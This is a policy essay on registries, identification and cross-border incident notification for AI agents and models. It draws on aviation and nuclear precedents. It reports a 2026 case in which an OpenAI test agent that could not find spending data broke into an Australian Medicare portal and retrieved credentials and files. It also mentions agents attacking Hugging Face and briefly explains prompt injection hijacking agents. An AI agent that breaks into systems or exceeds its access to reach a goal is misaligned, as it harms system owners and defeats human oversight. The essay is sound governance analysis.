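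In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. Its public registry would list its owners, the cryptographic keys that verify its signatures, and the powers of each agent. An entry might let one agent buy a certain type of asset, up to $10,000, until a given date. An act without the A-corp's digital certificate would not legally be the company's.

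### An unpaid order

Suppose an agent orders $8,000 of coffee machines from a wholesaler on 30 days' credit. The wholesaler delivers them, but nobody pays. The American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, argues that payment technology for agents is incomplete without ways to establish identity, record agreements and resolve disputes. The wholesaler needs some of these, such as a way to establish identity, before shipping the machines.

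| Field | Open to the wholesaler before shipping? | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and current status | Yes | Confirms that the registration is valid |
| Public key | Yes | Shows that this agent signed the order |
| Authority to place this order | Yes, as a yes or no | Makes it harder for the buyer to disown the order |
| Recipient for legal papers | Yes | Allows a claim to begin |
| Governing law and forum for disputes | Yes | Shows where and how to claim |
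| Bond or insurance, and how much remains uncommitted | Yes, if the wholesaler relies on it | Shows whether money is available |
| Principal's name and address | Yes for unsecured credit; otherwise closed | Identifies the debtor |
| Principal's owners, other purchases, instructions to the agent and activity logs | No, unless a court orders disclosure | Helps resolve a dispute over what the principal authorised |
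| Underlying model | No, unless a court orders disclosure | Matters if the agent malfunctioned |

The registry should confirm only whether an agent may make a given purchase, without revealing its spending limit. A seller who can see that an agent may spend up to $10,000 has little reason to offer it a price of $8,000. Arbel and colleagues compare the check to a card payment, which simply fails if it exceeds the cardholder's limit. To stop sellers from finding the limit by trial and error, the registry could accept only queries about orders that the agent has already signed.

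The principal's name is the hardest field to decide on. A shop paid in advance doesn't need it. Card payments show how it can stay hidden, since the merchant checks the card while the bank keeps the customer's details. But a wholesaler that gives unsecured credit should know who it is lending to. Under AULA, the registrar or a digital identity provider can confirm the principal's identity to the other party at first contact. A buyer who wants to remain anonymous could instead post a bond covering the order.

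If the wholesaler agreed to supply an anonymous buyer and the money doesn't arrive:

1. The wholesaler sends a demand to the registered recipient for legal papers.
2. It claims on the bond, if there is one.
3. If the bond doesn't pay, it asks a court to make the registrar release the principal's name. It supplies the signed order, proof of delivery and the unpaid invoice.
4. It sues the principal. If the principal replies that the agent exceeded its instructions, the court can order disclosure of the instructions and logs.

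A court order could cost more than many small debts are worth. For such debts, the registrar could release the name on the same evidence for a modest fee, as DVLA does with vehicle keepers' names.

Registration could also work against the wholesaler. Arbel and colleagues explain that American law generally lets outsiders rely on a company representative's apparent authority without investigating private limits on it. If the wholesaler shipped the machines after the registry returned a "no", it would struggle to claim that the agent seemed to have authority. That seems fair for a business placing large orders through software, but a small seller that never learned to use the registry could lose a claim it would win today.

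### Singapore's study

Singapore is studying whether the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could also identify and verify AI agents. Senior minister of state Jasmin Lau told Parliament on 4 November 2026 that the Infocomm Media Development Authority was working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google on the study, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*. The results will help the government decide whether it needs a national registry.

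Lau was answering Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament who had proposed an open registry where anyone could check an agent's identity and authority. Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* reports that Tin modelled her proposal on Singpass, the national digital identity system, and that in October the four companies demonstrated a "Chain of Trust" design for verifying agents during transactions across platforms.

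Slides from a March workshop at the UN telecommunications agency (ITU, 2026) show how an agent's domain entry might look. The owner of an existing domain adds a label containing the agent's name and the protocol it uses. Most businesses already have a domain, and according to the slides, all of the roughly 1,000 domain registries support a takedown process. The slides present the scheme as a way to solve "a small part" of the problem of finding and identifying agents.

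That modesty is sensible, because a domain entry shows only who controls the domain. If a software company runs agents for 10,000 customers under its own domain, the coffee wholesaler would learn the company's name but not which customer the agent was acting for. It would still need separate records of the agent's authority and any bond. Lau told Parliament that someone must answer for every agent. The domain name system could supply only part of the link between an agent and whoever answers for it.

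The government is also building a simpler registry for its own use, which will track the ownership and activity of agents used by about 150,000 public officers (Malay Mail, 2026). This registry can work even while liability law is unsettled, because the government already knows who employs the officers. For agents in general, The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* quotes the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, as saying in January that it was "too early" to decide how to assign liability for the agent itself. She added that consumer protection law still applied.

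### Copies, forgeries and privacy

An agent can copy itself faster than any registrar could process the copies. Davis Wright Tremaine cites an investigation by the evaluator METR that found about 700 agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Registering each agent separately would have produced about 700 entries naming the same company. One entry would have been enough to identify a defendant, although an investigator would want records for each copy to work out what happened.

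Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Arbel and colleagues expect a live check to take 100 to 300 milliseconds, so the shortest-lived agents would be gone before it finished. AULA gives each copy of an agent a "child" entry under the original, and a record of the copy's actions remains after the copy is gone. Registering only the original agent and letting it issue signed, short-lived credentials to its copies, with the operator keeping the logs, would probably cost less. But a dishonest operator could then alter or delete the logs, so the registry would need to hold at least a cryptographic fingerprint of them.

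Copies also make spending limits unreliable. If 50 copies can each place an order of up to $10,000, they can commit their principal to $500,000 even though each order passes its check. A $10,000 bond would cover 2% of that. The registry would have to apply one limit to the whole group and deduct each order as it arrives.

Forging an identifier is hard if the agent must sign each order with a secret key, because copying the public number doesn't reveal the key. Thieves can still steal keys, and Chan and colleagues warn that the organisations issuing digital certificates have known security weaknesses. A subtler problem is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent reads. A hijacked agent still has a genuine identifier and signs with the right key, so anyone who looks it up in the registry will find its real principal, who never wanted the goods. Certificates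 of good behaviour can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that websites with a privacy seal from the company TrustARC were less trustworthy than those without one.

Even if a registry hides users' names, stolen registry data could show attackers which agents handle valuable business and which websites they visit. If every seller checks the registry live, the registrar also builds a record of who trades with whom. AULA reduces this problem by letting sellers check a stored copy of the public records, but an old copy may still list an agent that the registry has since revoked. A wholesaler giving 30 days' credit should make the live check, while a shop selling a prepaid $5 item can rely on a copy or skip the check.

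### Whether agents should be legal persons

Some authors would let agents sue and be sued in their own names. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes persons that the law creates, such as companies, from human beings, whom the law recognises. Registering a birth gives a legal identity to a child who already exists. A-corps and Werbach's standard tier resemble companies, because the legal entity doesn't exist until it is registered.

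Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei to create companies of this type, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. They warn that owners could escape liability by shifting it onto an agent, and they doubt that accountability requires personhood.

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan goes further, arguing that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. In a paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Rajagopalan points out that for two thousand years the law's non-human persons, including companies and Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders, whom a court can find, question and replace. If an agent has no identifiable developer or operator, making it a person gives the claimant a defendant to name but no representative, assets or way to stop the agent, so the coffee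 wholesaler could win its case and collect nothing. Rajagopalan would instead combine registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's life, and suspension.

This is a strong objection to personhood alone, but most of the registration proposals already include some of those elements. Hadfield accepts that an agent with legal personhood would also need assets or insurance. An A-corp must have human owners, though a seller would still want to know how much money it has.

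Arbel and colleagues also give a reason for personhood that doesn't depend on finding a human defendant. They expect AI systems to pursue goals that their users can't fully control, and they want the law to deter the systems directly. They predict that an AI that controls an A-corp's money will share control only with AIs that have similar goals, so that over time each A-corp will behave like a single agent with money to lose. This assumes that the AIs care about the money enough for a fine to change what they do. The wholesaler needs only an owner or a funded bond to claim against, whether or not the AIs care about money.

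### Agents that nobody registers

Voluntary registration would probably work fairly well for the wholesaler, which can refuse an order from an unregistered agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that it would fail elsewhere because accident victims don't choose the agent that injures them, some agents will lie about who they represent, some customers want secrecy for illegal deals, and some businesses would rather not ask. They would therefore require registration for economically significant actions and make businesses check for it, as McKernon and colleagues propose for models. A business that failed to check could share liability for any resulting harm. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

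Broughel, who writes about regulation, asks how a law can require anything of an agent that has no owner. The essay Broughel is responding to would put the duty on companies that sell computing power or move money, since even an ownerless agent needs their services. These companies would have to tell agents apart from people and ordinary software, but Chan and colleagues note that the usual tests for this are unreliable. A payment company worried about liability might therefore demand identification from everyone. Hadfield and colleagues add that strict controls could push agents towards cryptocurrency, where fewer companies run checks.

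Counterparty checks also do little against an agent that breaks into a system, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, because the agent has no reason to show the victim its identifier. A registry could help the victim of a similar attack only if a company the agent dealt with openly, such as one that rented it computing power, had checked its registration and kept a record.

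## Notice between states and the 2026 Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and reported it in September by email to a public mailbox. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Australia's parliament that reporting such breaches was voluntary, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

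### The breach

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account. The company had asked the agent to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The agent had trouble finding the figures and gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for data on Australia's public health insurance. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server.

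The direct harm seems to have been small. Defence minister Richard Marles said the portal held no individual claims, bank details or medical histories (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI's agents also retrieved system information and statistics from two state government bodies, and tried and failed to get past access controls at a national health statistics institute.

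OpenAI had not released the model. The company described it as experimental, internal-only and not intended for the public, and ran it without all the safeguards it uses in its products. A registry that requires an entry only at release would not have listed it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of government emails and texts. It puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, still 18 June in California. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August.

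| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Break-in (18 June, California time) to discovery by OpenAI | 54 |
| Discovery to OpenAI's email of 10 September | 30 |
| Email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 9 |
| Prime minister's office hearing of it to public announcement on 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face break-in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the next 30 days "validating and investigating the facts". Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, but the government still had no formal notice.

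OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. at an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses to collect security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency's cybersecurity staff began checking the flaw the following Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. OpenAI had spent a month checking its facts, and the email said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The company corrected this in a public statement later that month, which listed credentials among the things the model retrieved.

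### Australia's response and the law

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up a task force and ordered a rapid review. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Kwon said the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI had already acted on that lesson the week before the hearing, when it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

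On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that it did not publish the findings. One recommendation is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Albanese plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and create a regulator that can penalise AI companies. Head Topics adds that companies reporting on time should get some protection from penalties. This would help, because a company facing a large fine has a reason not to search its old logs thoroughly.

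Australian law already prohibits breaking into computers, and the Criminal Code can apply to conduct abroad that has its result in Australia. Fault is harder to establish, because the Code's basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. An AI agent isn't a legal person, and OpenAI says it neither intended the break-in nor knew about it until August. A prosecutor could try to attribute fault to the company by showing that its corporate culture tolerated such conduct, but that would be difficult to prove for an accident during testing.

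Nobody has tested whether the agent broke any current law. Head Topics reports that it did not, but Marles said in September that the breach raised questions about this. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The review recommended considering a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct, which could avoid the argument about what the company knew.

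### What a registry would have changed

| Record | Entry for this model? | Would it have warned Australia? |
|---|---|---|
| International register modelled on the one for space objects | Only if states had to register models at training | No, though an entry would name a responsible state |
| Confidential national registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues | No, because the duty begins at release | No |
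| China's filings | No, because they cover services offered to the public | No |
| EU notification | Doubtful for a model kept for research | No |
| US reporting rule proposed in 2024 | Yes, if training exceeded 10^26 operations | No, because the reports were for one government |
| New York's registry, from 2027 | No, because it lists developers | No |
| Agent registry | Only if it covered agents under internal testing | Only if the agent showed an identifier and someone checked it |

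An agent registry comes closest to helping. This agent started with an ordinary research task on public websites, so its requests could have carried an identifier from the start, unlike those of an agent that sets out to hide. But Services Australia didn't notice the break-in, so its staff had no reason to look anything up. If they had noticed, the logs might have confused them. At the health statistics institute, OpenAI's agents worked partly through other companies' browsing and download services, and the logs could have shown the names of those services instead of OpenAI's.

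Once OpenAI's email reached the right people, Australia knew whose agent it was. Australia needed someone to detect the break-in and a rule requiring that person to report it to an official who would act. No one needed a model's parameter count or a list of its owners.

A registry that gave the United States exclusive jurisdiction over the model, like a flag state's jurisdiction over its ships on the high seas, would have made matters worse, because Australia would have had to ask the US government to act.

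### A standing entry and a notice of an event

A registry entry describes something that continues to exist. The registrant files it before anyone knows whether it will matter, and it can be useful for years. A notice reports an event to the people it may affect, who must receive it in time to act, so it may lose most of its value within days.

Governments faced this problem after a nuclear reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected contamination on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet government announced the accident at about 9 p.m. that day, nearly 68 hours after the explosion. Other countries lost time they could have used to warn farmers, test food and prepare hospitals.

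The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* exactly five months after the explosion. Its duty to notify applies when three conditions are met:

- an accident involves a nuclear facility or activity under a state's jurisdiction or control, such as a reactor or the transport of nuclear fuel;
- radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape;
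- the material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for radiation safety in another state.

The state must then "forthwith" tell the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and must also tell the IAEA. The first notice covers only the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. Article 5 lists further information that the state must provide promptly and keep updating. The table applies those fields to the Medicare breach.

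| Field in the 1986 convention | Equivalent for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| Time, location and nature of the accident | 19 June, Medicare statistics portal, unauthorised access |
| Facility or activity involved | OpenAI's internal evaluation of an unreleased model |
| Cause and likely development | The agent was looking for spending data; whether it could still get in |
| Character and amount of the release | Files, credentials and statistics retrieved; files written |
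| Weather and water conditions that affect its spread | Whether the flaw remained open and other agents had found it |
| Results of environmental monitoring | Relevant activity logs |
| Protective measures taken or planned | Network restrictions, closing the flaw, changing credentials |
| Predicted behaviour of the release over time | Possible later use of the credentials or files |

OpenAI could have supplied the first two rows on the day it discovered the breach. Under a rule like the convention's, it would have sent those rows and added the rest as it learned more, correcting the statement about credentials when necessary.

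The convention also includes a small standing registry. Article 7 requires each state to name its competent authorities and a contact point that can send and receive notices at any hour, and the IAEA keeps the list up to date. A similar entry for Australia could have helped OpenAI on 10 September. The Australian government would still have needed a procedure for passing the warning on, since the email took nine days to reach several of the offices responsible for AI and cybersecurity.

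Copying the convention for AI would leave a gap in reporting. The convention makes national governments responsible for notification, so the American government would have to notify Australia, but it could do so only after hearing from OpenAI. California's incident law was already in force, but it probably didn't require a report, because its definition of loss of control, like New York's, requires death or bodily injury. A treaty would need to make each country impose a wider reporting duty on its developers. A company could also notify the victim directly, which would be faster, while its government sends the formal notice.

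An AI agent's break-in is harder to detect than a radiation leak. Sweden could measure radiation without Soviet cooperation, but Services Australia did not detect the break-in. A deadline counted from discovery would have shortened only the 30 days between discovery and the email (second row of the delay table). Under a 72-hour rule, the email would have gone out by 14 August, still 57 days after the break-in. A notification treaty therefore needs a duty to monitor agents as they run. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff to review it urgently.

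### Incident reports in the European Union

The EU has a domestic version of this duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The code of practice turns this into deadlines, counted from when a company learns that its model was involved:

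- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property.

The report gives the harm, who was affected, the chain of events, the model involved and the dates of the incident, as far as the company knows them. The company then files further reports until the matter is resolved. Under the five-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 16 August, 25 days before it emailed Australia.

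It is uncertain whether Article 55 of the EU AI Act covered the breach. The Act may not apply to a model kept for research, and access to aggregate statistics on another continent may not meet its definition of a serious incident. Any report would also have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which has no duty to warn a country outside the EU, and the Act's confidentiality rules limit what the Office could share. The EU could fix this with a narrow exception that lets the Office immediately tell an affected government the time of an incident, the system affected and whom to contact at the developer.

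### What treaty proposals would have states declare

Most treaty proposals concern standing declarations about AI development and would require much more than the space register does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 before they start, submitting the training code and an estimate of the compute. They would also place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility the coalition can monitor.

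States would make these declarations to the coalition's technical body. Its staff would see sensitive data under supervision, with a log of who looked at what and safeguards against copying. The treaty's thresholds are very low. It would ban training at one tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The treaty would almost certainly have prohibited OpenAI's experimental model, so it addresses the Medicare problem by stopping such models from existing. The proposal acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

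Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose something less restrictive in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes already exist in several countries, so governments wouldn't need to create a new secretariat. But an American developer's secrets might then reach officials in other countries, including countries that want to build competing models.

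Australia would not have learned of the breach from either kind of declaration. A declared model might have been easier to investigate afterwards, but the agreement would still need a separate duty to notify a state whose systems a model has entered.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI that would include incident reports. It would be negotiated while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The target for signing it is a summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

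*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four principles: human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks and public benefit. Under the second, developers would be open with governments and the public about the risks they know of and "quick to report incidents". According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham told members of parliament that independent experts might work inside AI laboratories. These experts could check whether a company had reported everything it found.

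The proposal doesn't yet define an incident, set a deadline or list what a report must contain. It also doesn't specify whether a developer must notify the harmed country or only the developer's own government, the distinction that mattered to Australia. Some of this may become clearer because Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

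Burnham's government also has a domestic bill that would require providers of essential services, such as health and energy, to report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours. But a provider can't report an attack it hasn't noticed, so the Medicare breach is a good argument for putting a reporting duty on the developer as well.

### Would a state warn its rivals?

The main objection to all these schemes is that governments won't reveal strategic capabilities to rivals. If an experimental American model had broken into a Chinese ministry, a notice would disclose that the model existed and was good at hacking. China might treat the break-in as a deliberate attack and the notice as an admission. It might also object to other states learning that the ministry had a weakness.

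President Trump has shown little interest in such commitments. The Associated Press quotes a post in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The White House has even asked American developers to delay giving new models to the AI Security Institute in Britain, a US ally.

One reply is to keep notices very short. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The notice gave the planned date, launch area and impact area. It did not have to describe the missile's design or the purpose of the test, and it reduced the risk that one side would mistake a test for an attack. An AI notice could similarly give the affected system, the time, what the agent took or changed, and a contact. The victim can fix the flaw without knowing how OpenAI trained the model, although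 the breach itself will reveal something about the model's abilities.

A trusted secretariat could handle information that governments don't want to send each other. The IAEA already passes on nuclear notices, and the 1986 convention allows a state to give information in confidence. A secretariat for AI could hold a declaration under seal and release part of it to an affected state after an incident. States would have to trust its staff and computers, which would be as tempting to spies as a confidential national registry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) examines ways to check what chips are doing while revealing little about the models on them, but says many of the necessary devices have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

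Access could also depend on who needs the information:

| Reader | What it could receive |
|---|---|
| Affected state | The full notice, immediately |
| Secretariat | The same notice, plus confidential details of the model if the treaty requires them |
| Other states | A warning about any flaw they share, without naming the victim |
| Public | A summary after the victim has closed the flaw |

These replies work better for incidents than for standing declarations. The affected state can usually use a short notice immediately, whereas a rival can study a list of training runs for years. Governments would probably still exclude military and intelligence models. The 1986 convention makes notices about nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, although all five recognised nuclear powers said they would give them. An AI convention with the same exception would still have covered the Medicare breach,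 because a company's civilian research model caused it.

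## Data fields and access rules compared by purpose

New York's registry collects information about developers' owners and the EU's notification covers their models, but neither covers both. Either choice can be right, because an official counting models needs different information from a claimant looking for someone to sue.

The table rates each field for each of the three purposes. A field is necessary if the registry would usually fail at that purpose without it, and useful if it helps but readers could manage without it.

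| Field | Identification | Notification | Jurisdiction and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Necessary: picks out one model even after a new name | Necessary: lets readers match a warning to a product | Useful: links a product to its developer, though a product name may do |
| Version history | Necessary: shows which systems count as one model | Useful: shows which versions may share a flaw | Useful: shows which version was current on the date of the harm |
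| Developer | Useful: gives officials someone to question | Necessary: tells buyers and states whom they are dealing with | Necessary: names a possible defendant |
| Owners | Unneeded: a new owner doesn't change the model | Useful: shows who controls the developer | Useful: may lead to a parent company with money |
| Legal contact | Unneeded: plays no part in describing the model | Unneeded: an agent for legal papers can't act on an urgent warning | Necessary: a lawsuit has to start with someone who can accept papers |
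| Place of training and hosting | Useful: officials can compare it with records of clusters | Useful: shows which states could inspect or stop the machines | Necessary, by country: shows whose authorities can act on the machines |
| Compute | Necessary where the law sets a compute threshold | Unneeded: a victim can close a flaw without it | Unneeded: a large model isn't evidence of fault |
| Capabilities and test results | Useful: can reveal a small but dangerous model | Useful: suggests what an intruding model could do next | Useful: may show that the developer knew of a risk |
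| Security measures | Unneeded: they don't distinguish one model from another | Unneeded: publishing them would help thieves | Useful: shows how careful the developer was if stolen weights cause harm |
| Insurance | Unneeded: plays no part in describing the model | Useful: a buyer can see whether cover exists | Useful: shows whether there is money for a claim |
| Incident contact | Useful: helps officials clear up an entry | Necessary: someone must answer at any hour | Unneeded: this person may have no authority to accept legal papers |

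Each purpose requires only three fields, and no field is required for all three purposes. A registry could serve every purpose at a basic level with seven fields: identifier, version history, developer, legal contact, country, compute and incident contact. McKernon and colleagues propose eleven groups of fields, partly because they want officials to learn enough from the entries to write future rules.

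None of these fields identifies the company that was running the model when it caused harm. Under the AI LEAD Act, the US Senate bill on product liability, a court could hold that company liable in the developer's place if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress. Businesses would then have their own reason to check a developer's insurance before choosing its model.

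### Who needs to read the record

Access should depend on who has to act on an entry. When the registry's purpose is identification, that is usually the regulator, who can count models and apply thresholds without showing the entries to anyone else. Outsiders can't correct errors in closed entries, so the regulator needs inspectors who can compare them with developers' own files. If the law requires buyers to check that a model is registered, they need a yes-or-no search but not the entry itself.

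Notification works only if the affected party can read the record or receives a message in time. An open register is enough for a buyer who knows which product to look up, but a victim that, like Services Australia, hasn't noticed a break-in needs someone to send a warning to its government's registered contact. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) predicts that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.

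For liability purposes, a claimant must be able to find the responsible person before suing. The developer's name and legal contact should therefore be open to everyone, or at least to anyone with modest evidence of a loss, which is how Britain treats the names of vehicle keepers. The AI LEAD Act takes the open approach, with a public registry of foreign developers' agents. Each developer would give the Attorney General its full legal name and address, the same details for its agent, and the agent's written acceptance. It would have 15 days to report a change of agent. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a developer without an agent from offering its product. Ownership details and test results can stay confidential until a court orders their release.

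### Where the purposes conflict

A state that wants warning of a new model needs the developer to register it before training ends, when the developer can't yet report test results or the compute used for fine-tuning. Other industries already have to register early. McKernon and colleagues note that American drug companies must register a new drug before clinical trials, pesticide makers before manufacturing, and nuclear operators from the design phase.

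An AI registry could date each figure and label it as planned, estimated or measured. If a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses 3 × 10^26, the entry should keep both numbers. Officials could then see which developers regularly underestimate, and reserve penalties for false final figures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) similarly suggests that incident report fields that are hard to assess at first, such as the number of people harmed, could be optional or come in a follow-up.

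Full technical data and wide access are harder to combine, so registries usually publish part of each record and keep the rest confidential. According to McKernon and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a drug's basic details and approval status but keeps proprietary clinical trial data confidential. The EU's chemicals register publishes a substance's classification and labelling, but not its full composition or manufacturing process. An AI registry could similarly publish the fact that a model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and give only the regulator the exact figure.

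*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, recommends protecting privacy by using categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports. This would work badly for frontier developers because there are so few. If a category needs five companies to hide any one of them, there could be only three categories even with 15 companies, the US Commerce Department's highest estimate.

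The third conflict is that a model's identifier should be permanent, but the company legally responsible for the model, and where that company is based, can change. Apple's Chinese filing number begins with "Shanghai" and "Apple", which would mislead readers if another company took over the service. A number that names no company or place avoids this, and the registry can list the developer, owners and legal contacts separately, with start and end dates for each role. If a Californian company sells a model to a firm in Dubai on 1 July, someone harmed by the model in June can still find the Californian company.

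McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries could recognise one another's registrations, so that one filing satisfies several governments. That makes sense for technical fields, but each country should still require a local legal contact so that claimants there can sue without serving papers abroad.

### Candour and lawsuits

A developer that files a frank test result may be giving evidence against itself. To win a failure-to-warn claim under the AI LEAD Act, a claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk, or reasonably should have foreseen it, when the product left its control. A registry entry showing that the model broke into 14 of 20 practice networks would help prove this. The developer's lawyers might therefore advise it to test less or describe the results vaguely, although ignorance wouldn't protect it if it reasonably should have foreseen the risk.

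Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem since the 1960s. From January 1968, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promised not to punish pilots and controllers for near collisions they reported, in order to encourage reporting (FAA, *Near Midair Collision Study*, 1968). Eisenbraun, in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), writes that the FAA revoked this immunity after about a year and abandoned the scheme because reports then fell sharply. The timing is doubtful, because the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the immunity to the end of 1971. Eisenbraun also gives no report counts and relies on congressional testimony from people defending a later immunity, so the episode is weak evidence that removing immunity reduces reporting.

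An airliner crash that killed 92 people in Virginia in December 1974 helped prompt another attempt, a reporting programme that the FAA started in April 1975. The FAA offered to waive punishment, but most aviation groups opposed the programme because they distrusted the agency. A year later NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, took over the reports. Its staff aimed to remove the reporter's identity from each report within 72 hours.

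Reports increased about tenfold when NASA's system began. The system soon received more than 5,000 a year, though its designers had expected 2,000, and about 70% contained information on human error. The increase was probably due more to NASA's independence than to immunity, because the FAA had already offered immunity in 1975. Supporters, however, gave the immunity much of the credit.

In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, told Congress that this immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977. The agency completed 324 in the same period, so it lost about a quarter of its cases. Bond also complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked actions failed only because the FAA hadn't checked with NASA within the 45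 days allowed.

Bond wanted to abolish the waiver but settled for narrowing it. The new version protected only people who filed a report themselves within ten days and had no earlier violation since the programme began. The FAA could still record a violation, but could not impose a fine or suspension. The waiver had never covered crimes or accidents. Blanket immunity evidently wasn't essential, because pilots kept reporting after the change. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes a rise from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000, though growing air traffic and wider awareness may explain much of it.

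Denmark provides better evidence because the protection there ended suddenly. In 1997 the Danish aviation authority had to disclose the contents of its safety reports under freedom of information law. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 figure, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors.

In 2001 a Danish law made the reports confidential and barred prosecutions based on them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says that flight reports then rose by more than 75%. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so the protections can't explain the whole increase. If the number of reports had stayed at half its 1996 level until then, a 75% rise would have brought it to only about 88% of the 1996 level.

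Dekker and Laursen write that reporting systems that became confidential all received many more reports, and that reports fell sharply or stopped when court proceedings threatened to expose the people who filed them.

More reports don't make flying safer by themselves. Danish officials used their reports to trace a problem, private pilots straying onto runways, to one airport with a complicated layout, and they began a safety campaign in 2002. Christensen gives 23 such incidents that year, 52 the next and 9 in 2006. These figures come from the reporting system, so the early rise may reflect greater awareness, and some of the later fall may reflect less reporting by pilots.

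This evidence mostly concerns individuals who were afraid of losing their licences. The American waiver protects them from the FAA but not from a victim's lawsuit, whereas AI developers are companies that also worry about damages and their reputation. The nearest evidence on companies comes from cyber-attacks. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods draw on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They found that lawyers for hacked companies often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, refuse to share written findings with regulators, and increasingly ask for no final report at all. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that AI companies will behave the same way. The interviews are good evidence that fear of lawsuits suppresses information, but they don't show how much more companies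 would disclose if the law protected them.

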